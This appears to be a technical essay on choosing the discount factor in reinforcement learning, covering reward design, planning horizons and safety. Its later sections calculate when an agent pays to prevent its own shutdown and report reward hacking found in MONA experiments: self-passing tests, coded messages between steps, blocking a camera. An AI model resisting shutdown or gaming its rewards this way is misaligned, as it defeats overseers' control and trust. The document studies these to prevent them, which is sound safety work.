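Liu and colleagues argue that GRPO cannot provide this incentive, and that earlier projects therefore had to tune a limit on the number of turns. But when the only reward comes at the end, a developer can multiply it by γ once per turn before passing it to GRPO, as Ayoub and colleagues did with tokens. GRPO would still give every turn in an interaction the same credit.

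Discounting makes later losses count for less, so it can encourage extra turns when wrong answers have a negative reward. Liu and colleagues gave a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and found that the agent overused its search tool on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts. They say that these rewards have the same optimal policy in theory as 1 and 0. That is true at γ = 1, but their settings list γ = 0.9 for question answering. At that value, an agent with a 30% chance of being right has an expected return of −0.4 if it answers now and −0.36 if it first makes a pointless search, so it does better by delaying. On mathematics problems, where they used γ = 1, the same rewards did not increase tool use. Discounting fits both results, but they did not test it as an explanation.

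A penalty per tool call would discourage such searches, but its size matters as much as in the corridor. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a model trained with a search tool averaged 43.7% on seven question-answering tests, compared with 22.7% for one trained without it. On those averages, a penalty of 0.1 per call would make the tool worth using for at most two calls per question. With discounting at 0.9 per turn instead, it would be worth using for up to six extra turns. The penalty would also apply to failed searches, so the agent would gain most by skipping the tool on questions where a search was unlikely to succeed.

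## Choosing the horizon for the task, for learning or for safety

A designer may choose γ to express how much delay matters in the task, to help the algorithm learn, or to make the agent safer. These aims can require different values. A warehouse owner may care about next week as much as this week, which suggests a γ close to 1. The engineers may find that training is stable only for γ up to 0.99, and a safety reviewer may want an agent that ignores everything after its next move.

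Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* distinguishes two discount factors: the problem-side γ, which expresses the task, and the algorithmic γ, which suits the learning algorithm. The algorithmic γ is never larger than the problem-side γ. In the deep-learning papers Knox has seen, the algorithmic γ is at most 0.999 and usually no more than 0.99.

### Discounting as a statement of preferences

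If a designer values a reward 1% less for each step of delay, then γ = 0.99 is part of the task, and changing it would be as wrong as changing the rewards. But even consistent preferences may not fit any single γ.

Pitis gives the example of an agent that walks along a cliff forever on one of three parallel paths, which are the task's only states. It can jump down one level at a time but cannot climb back up. The designer assigns a utility to each way of walking. The last column shows the values that result at γ = 0.9 from rewards chosen to fit the five lower rows.

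| Behaviour | Designer's utility | Value at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay on the high path | 50 | −30 |
| Stay on the middle path | 0 | −20 |
| Stay on the low path | 100 | 100 |
| Start high, jump down twice at once | 70 | 70 |
| Start in the middle, jump down at once | 80 | 80 |
| Start high, wait one step, then jump down twice | 60 | 60 |
| Start in the middle, wait one step, then jump down | 70 | 70 |

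The first two rows are wrong and in the wrong order. Jumping from the middle path is worth 80 if done at once and 70 if done after waiting one step, so the reward for that step must be 70 − 80γ. On the high path, the same comparison gives 60 − 70γ. The middle path's reward is therefore larger by 10(1−γ) per step, which adds up to exactly 10 after discounting over an endless walk. For any fixed γ below 1, the middle path is worth 10 more than the high path, although the designer values it at 50 less.

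An agent that finds the optimal policy is unaffected, since it jumps down to the low path as soon as it can. Pitis proves that for any γ below 1, some reward function gives the optimal policy its correct value. The problem affects an agent that cannot find or represent the optimal policy and has to choose among worse ones. If this agent could only stay on its starting level, it would pick the middle path over the high one.

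Pitis shows that the designer's utilities satisfy seven axioms of rational planning, so anyone who calls them irrational has to reject an axiom. The axioms allow the discount to depend on the state and action. A reward of 25 and a discount of 0.5 for each step on the high path give 25/(1−0.5) = 50, as required, and a reward of 0 with a discount of 0.875 works for the middle path.

A discount can exceed 1 for some steps. Suppose the agent trips half the time it tries to stay on the high path, and when it trips, it slides down to the middle and then jumps to the low path. With a discount of 1.2 on the high path, the value U of trying to stay satisfies U = 25 + 1.2(0.5U + 0.5 × 80), so U = 182.5. The value is finite because the probability that the agent is still on the high path halves with each step, while the weight on rewards grows by only 20%.

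White also lets the discount vary, but keeps it between 0 and 1 and sets it for each transition (the state, action and next state together). In one example, a taxi must collect a passenger and drive to a destination. It receives a penalty of 1 for most steps and slightly more for turning, and the penalty for turning is twice as large with a passenger on board. With a discount of 0 at the pickup, the agent chooses the approach with the smallest turning penalties and ignores which way the taxi will face afterwards, for a total reward of −8. With a discount of 0.1 at the pickup and 0.99 elsewhere, it approaches from the better side, for a total of −7.7. Both routes have the same number of moves, so counting even a tenth of the later turning penalties is enough to decide between them.

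The taxi's discounts divide a job into parts that are easier to learn. They don't describe how anyone values time, since White compares the policies by their undiscounted totals. In theory, a constant γ close to 1 should also yield the better route, but in White's calculations numerical imprecision led to a worse one.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out when preferences can be turned into rewards at all. The reward hypothesis, proposed by Richard Sutton, holds that every goal amounts to maximising an expected sum of rewards. Bowling and colleagues begin with preferences between histories, which are records of everything the agent observed and did, and between lotteries over histories. Four standard axioms of rational choice ensure that a utility u represents these preferences. Rewards that depend only on the latest step require a fifth condition.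 For each possible step t, there must be a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for any histories A and B,

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) · (u(A) − u(B))

Adding the same step to the start of two histories therefore shrinks the difference between them by a factor that depends only on that step. The paper proves that a suitable reward function and discount exist if and only if all five conditions hold.

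This gives designers a way to work out the problem-side γ. Suppose 100 uneventful steps are added to the start of two histories, one ending in a safe arrival and the other in a crash. At γ = 0.99, the difference in value between them shrinks to 37% of what it was. If the designer thinks the difference matters just as much as before, γ should be 1 for those steps.

The theorem also fits the earlier results on reward scale and per-step costs. The preferences determine the reward function up to a positive multiplier, so the designer can rescale the rewards but not add a constant to them.

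Some goals fail the fifth condition. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that randomly receives a reward of 0 or 1 and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If it dislikes variation in its total strongly enough, it chooses the opposite of the first. Its preference about the second step depends on the first, so a reward based only on the latest step can't express it. Adding the first reward to the state solves this.

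Even when a single γ fits, people may find it hard to state accurately. Pitis notes that raising γ from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of a constant reward by more than 10%. For tasks that end, Knox recommends setting γ to 1 in the problem definition. He argues that people don't appear to judge outcomes by exponential discounting, and that undiscounted returns are easier to interpret. For example, with a reward of −1 per step, the return is minus the number of steps to the goal.

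### Shorter horizons for learning

An agent can sometimes do better on a long-horizon task by planning over a shorter horizon. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, by Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, shows this for agents that plan with an environment model estimated from data. Errors in the model accumulate along a plan, so a long plan may depend mostly on those errors.

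Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues (2022), in *POMRL*, restate the bound that Jiang and colleagues derived on how much return the agent loses. It takes a simple form when written in terms of effective horizons. Let H be the horizon used for evaluation, h the shorter one used for planning, and e a measure of the model's error. With rewards between 0 and 1, the loss is at most

(H − h) + 2e · h(h − 1)

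The first term is the cost of ignoring later rewards, and it vanishes when h = H. The second is the cost of trusting an inaccurate model, which grows roughly with the square of the planning horizon. If e stays fixed, the bound is smallest at

h = ½ + 1/(4e)

or at H if that is shorter. For H = 100 and e = 0.01, the best planning horizon is 25.5 steps, or γ = 0.961. The error e shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so four times as much data roughly doubles the best horizon. (The bound is slightly more complicated than this, because e also includes the number of policies that could be optimal at the chosen γ.)

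The bound explains the trade-off, but it is too loose to use for choosing γ. In this example, it guarantees a loss of no more than 87 when the largest possible loss is 100. For a problem with 10 states and two actions, reducing e to 0.01 with 95% confidence could take about 68,000 samples for each state and action. In practice, far fewer samples can be useful. Khetarpal and colleagues tested a random problem of this size with 5, 10, 20 and 50 samples per state and action. More samples reduced the loss and raised the best planning γ, as the theory predicts. Giving the agent accurate prior knowledge of the environment had the same effect.

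Hidden information is another reason to plan less far ahead. In *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, Lefebvre and Durand (2025) generated 10,000 random problems with 10 states and two actions. They then merged states, leaving the agent with eight, six, four, two or just one distinct observation. For each version, they lowered γ from 1 in steps of 0.01 until the optimal policy changed. With fewer observations, γ could usually go lower before this happened, so a short horizon did less harm. With only one observation, even γ = 0 gave the optimal policy. An agent has less reason to plan when it cannot tell where it is, because it has little control over where it goes next.

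They also trained neural-network agents to balance a pole on a cart, using five discount factors from 0 to 0.98 and three levels of sensor noise, with 10 agents for each combination. Without noise, γ = 0.98 did best, but with moderate noise a lower γ could do better. With heavy noise, no agent learned the task.

This experiment is weaker evidence about the optimal policy than the random problems are. The reward is the same as in Sutton and Barto's episodic version, with a limit of 500 steps. Without noise, if the pole can stay up for all 500 steps, keeping it up is optimal at every γ above 0. Any differences in results between those discount factors must then come from learning. At γ = 0.24, a fall 20 steps away changes the return by less than a trillionth, far too little for a network to detect.

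Very high discount factors can also be hard to learn from. In *Reward Tweaking*, Tessler and Mannor (2020) trained agents on the one-legged robot Hopper with γ from 0.9 to 1 and scored them by total reward. Performance improved as γ rose to about 0.99 and then declined. They attribute the decline to unstable training.

### When the learning setting changes the task

A lower algorithmic γ may unintentionally change the agent's task, a problem Knox discusses under the heading "misalignment by discounting". Self-driving systems often act every 0.1 seconds. At that rate, with γ = 0.99, a reward 23 seconds away keeps 10% of its value and one 69 seconds away keeps 0.1%, so a car's current choices would hardly reflect anything more than a minute ahead.

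Tessler and Mannor show how a low γ can keep an agent from reaching its goal in a small grid. Each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the goal, except that steps in a puddle along the way give −0.5. The best route has a total reward of −6.5, but when γ is below about 0.7, the agent stays in the puddle and ends with −11. That threshold fits an agent that could reach the goal from the puddle in two steps at −1 each. Staying forever is worth −0.5/(1−γ) and leaving is worth −(1+γ), so leaving is better only when γ² exceeds 0.5, or γ > 0.707.

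A defender of training with a low γ can reply that the goal hasn't changed as long as people judge the agent by the original return. If a low γ improves scores on that return, it is useful like any other setting that improves training. This is a good defence when the designer measures the original return in situations where long-term consequences matter, but it fails if people look only at the discounted return.

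Designers can also compensate for the lower γ by changing the rewards. In the puddle example at γ = 0.5, staying is worth −1 and leaving is worth −1.5. A reward of more than 2 at the goal, received after the two costly steps, would make leaving the better choice. Yin and colleagues' larger terminal value, which stopped an agent from circling forever, works the same way.

Tessler and Mannor propose reward tweaking, a general method for finding replacement rewards whose discounted sum ranks runs in the same order as the original undiscounted total. For runs of limited length, such rewards always exist if γ is above 0. One solution is to multiply the reward at step t by γ^(−t), which exactly cancels the discount. But at γ = 0.9, the reward at step 100 would be about 38,000 times its original size. Such large numbers late in a run could bring back the instability that the lower γ was supposed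 to prevent.

Their algorithm instead learns the replacement rewards from experience. It compares pairs of past runs and adjusts the replacement rewards until the run with the higher original total also has the higher discounted total under the replacement rewards. They report better results on Hopper for the discount factors at which the agent had been too short-sighted, but the method did not fix the instability at higher discount factors. In general, the replacement rewards must depend on the time step as well as the state, which gives the agent more to learn.

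### Short horizons and shutdown

Some researchers want agents to have short horizons for safety reasons. An agent that gives the future little weight has less to gain from staying in operation. Knox quotes a proposal to forbid developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, partly out of concern that such agents might remove humans as obstacles to reward.

Suppose an agent earns a net reward of 0.1 per step, after any per-step cost, for as long as it runs. Its operators are about to shut it down, after which it would earn 0. It can prevent the shutdown and run forever by taking a one-off penalty of 5. Continuing is worth 0.1/(1−γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.99 and 1 at γ = 0.9, so the agent prevents the shutdown at γ = 0.99 but not at γ = 0.9. Its choice changes at γ = 0.98, where the effective horizon of 50 steps equals the penalty divided by the net reward per step.

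| Net reward per step | Value of continuing, γ = 0.9 | Value of continuing, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1, accepts shutdown | 10, pays 5 to avoid it |
| 1 | 10, pays 5 to avoid it | 100, pays 5 to avoid it |
| −0.02 | −0.2, wants to stop | −2, wants to stop |

Multiplying the rewards and the cost of 5 by the same number would change none of these choices. Raising only the reward for the task, as in the second row, makes even the short-sighted agent resist. A single large reward can also make it resist. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1,000 that arrives 50 steps from now is worth about 5.15, slightly more than the cost of 5. If avoiding shutdown has no cost, any positive net reward makes resisting worthwhile, whatever the discount factor. Lowering γ therefore protects the operators only if resisting is costly and the rewards for continuing are small.

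A per-step cost of 0.12 would turn the net reward of 0.1 into −0.02. The agent would then stop resisting shutdown, but termination bias would return. At γ = 0.99, the agent would accept a penalty of up to 2 to be shut down, even with its work unfinished. Setting the net reward to exactly zero is also impractical because rewards vary from state to state.

Reward tweaking, one of the repairs described above, can remove the safety benefit of lowering γ. If it succeeds, an agent with a low γ behaves as it would without discounting, so it avoids shutdown whenever an undiscounted agent would.

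*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proves that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions favor actions that keep more options open. One version of the result holds at any γ when one action leaves the agent with a copy of all the options that another action would leave, plus some others. Another version concerns agents that maximize average reward, the limit as γ approaches 1. These agents tend to head for larger sets of possible final outcomes, so they tend to avoid shutdown, which is usually just one outcome among many.

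In a small example, an agent can either enter a shutdown state and stay there, or pass through a corridor and then settle in one of three other states. Each state's reward, including the shutdown state's, is drawn independently from the same range. At γ = 0, the agent compares only the shutdown state with the corridor, so it avoids shutdown for half of the reward functions. As γ approaches 1, the corridor's reward stops affecting the choice, and the agent avoids shutdown unless that state has a higher reward than all three final states. It therefore avoids shutdown for 75% of the reward functions. A short horizon weakens the tendency to avoid shutdown in this example but does not reverse it.

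These theorems count reward functions and describe optimal policies. They don't establish how often training produces an agent that resists shutdown, because designers don't pick reward functions at random and trained agents are rarely optimal.

### Training methods that limit the agent's interest in the future

Setting γ to 0 normally makes an agent useless for tasks that need planning. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) try to avoid this with *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"). An overseer scores each action partly by how useful it looks for the future, and training optimises each action for its immediate score alone, so the foresight comes from the overseer's judgement. The agent gains nothing from an early action that sets up a high reward later, unless the overseer approves of that action when the agent takes it.

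"MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking" compares MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write easy tests that its own code could pass. In the second, a model that reviewed loan applications learned to pass information in coded form from its first step to its second. In the third, a grid task, an agent learned to block a camera to collect more reward than its designers intended. MONA prevented these strategies without requiring anyone to detect them.

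Under MONA, the agent has no incentive to learn the first move of a good plan if the overseer can't see that move's value. Knox and Stone's trainers faced a similar burden at γ = 0, where they had to approve each correct move. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, since one action can still earn an undeserved high score.

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) aim for an agent that works well for however long it runs but is neutral about how long that is. They divide the agent's reward by the most it could have earned in a run of that length, so a perfect short run scores as well as a perfect long one. They also reduce the reward each time the agent repeats a run length within a group of runs. The agent cannot tell which run in the group it is in, so its best policy is to choose between lengths at random and earn as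 much as it can at each.

In small grids where agents collected coins and could press a button to delay shutdown, agents trained this way learned both habits. In the shutdown example, such an agent has no reason to give up 5 units of reward for a longer run, because doing so lowers its score and the extra length adds nothing. This method discounts repeated run lengths, so it doesn't require a short planning horizon. These experiments didn't test whether the result carries over to capable agents.

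### The horizon of a trained model

A model trained on an objective with a short horizon may still plan over a longer one. Knox defines outer alignment as giving the optimiser a problem that matches what people want, whether or not the resulting solution does. The discount factor is part of that problem, so choosing it does not guarantee that the model will have the same horizon. Training only selects for behaviour that scores well, and models with different horizons can behave identically on the training tasks.

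In the trap-jackpot fork, for example, the same branch is optimal for every γ above 0.473, so a model trained there with γ = 0.5 can get a perfect score while planning as though γ were 0.99. That model would then avoid shutdown in the example above, although the training objective would not favor doing so. A language model may also have learned long-term planning from text before reinforcement learning begins, and short-horizon training might not remove it.

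One reply is that short-horizon training does discourage long-term plans when they require a sacrifice. At γ = 0.9, an agent that gives up 5 units of reward to avoid shutdown gains only 1, so training lowers the probability of that choice whenever it comes up. Designers can make sure it does by including tasks where short and long horizons lead to different actions. This argument doesn't cover long-term plans that require no sacrifice of reward during training.

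MONA's supporters can also claim, more narrowly, that training does not reinforce multi-step strategies the overseer would reject. The three experiments support this claim, and it can be true whatever goals the model already has. But it covers only what training adds, so it offers no protection against a model that was already far-sighted.

Designers can test the finished model's planning horizon by having it choose between smaller rewards now and larger ones later. They need several such choices, because very short-sighted and very far-sighted agents both go left in the hazard fork.

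### Checking rewards and γ together

Designers can catch many mistakes before training by ranking pairs of outcomes and calculating whether the rewards and γ give the same ranking. Knox calls this check the most powerful way he knows to find faults in a reward function. He compares a car that crashes halfway through its journey with one that stays parked. If the reward is +1 for each step of progress and −1 for a crash, a car that crashes after four steps scores +3 and a parked car scores 0. Of nine published reward functions for self-driving that allowed the comparison, seven scored the crash higher than staying parked.

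Few designers work out how rewards will add up without help. Knox reports a study in which 83% of reinforcement-learning experts instead chose rewards by ranking states from best to worst. For 53% of the experts, the optimal policy under their rewards did badly on a harder version of the task.

The list should include gambles, because a reward function can rank guaranteed outcomes correctly and still encourage too much risk. One reward function in Knox's review, for crossing an intersection, subtracts 0.01 per step and gives +1 for getting across and −10 for a collision. Suppose the car can also cancel its trip for a reward of 0. The table lists six outcomes from best to worst in a designer's view, with their returns at two per-step costs.

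| Outcome | Cost 0.01, γ = 1 | Cost 0.01, γ = 0.99 | Cost 0.001, γ = 1 | Cost 0.001, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe crossing, 20 steps | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Safe crossing, 80 steps | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| Safe crossing, 150 steps | −0.50 | −0.55 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Cancel the trip | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Crossing in 20 steps with a 10% chance of collision | −0.30 | −0.26 | −0.12 | −0.10 |
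| Collision at step 20 | −10.20 | −8.44 | −10.02 | −8.28 |

At the original step cost, the car prefers a 10% risk of collision to waiting 150 steps to cross safely. With γ = 0.99, it also prefers cancelling to taking 80 steps. Reducing the step cost to 0.001 corrects the order of preference at both discount factors.

Discounting can also make the car choose a riskier crossing. With the smaller per-step cost and γ = 1, a 20-step crossing with a 5% chance of collision scores 0.43, well below the 0.85 for the safe 150-step crossing. At γ = 0.99, the risky crossing scores 0.35 and the safe one 0.15, so the car takes the risk. Changing the collision reward to −100 makes the safe crossing better at both discount factors. The designer should therefore run the check with the algorithmic γ as well as the problem-side one, because training uses the algorithmic γ.

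A designer who worries about shutdown can add the choice between accepting it and paying to avoid it to the list.
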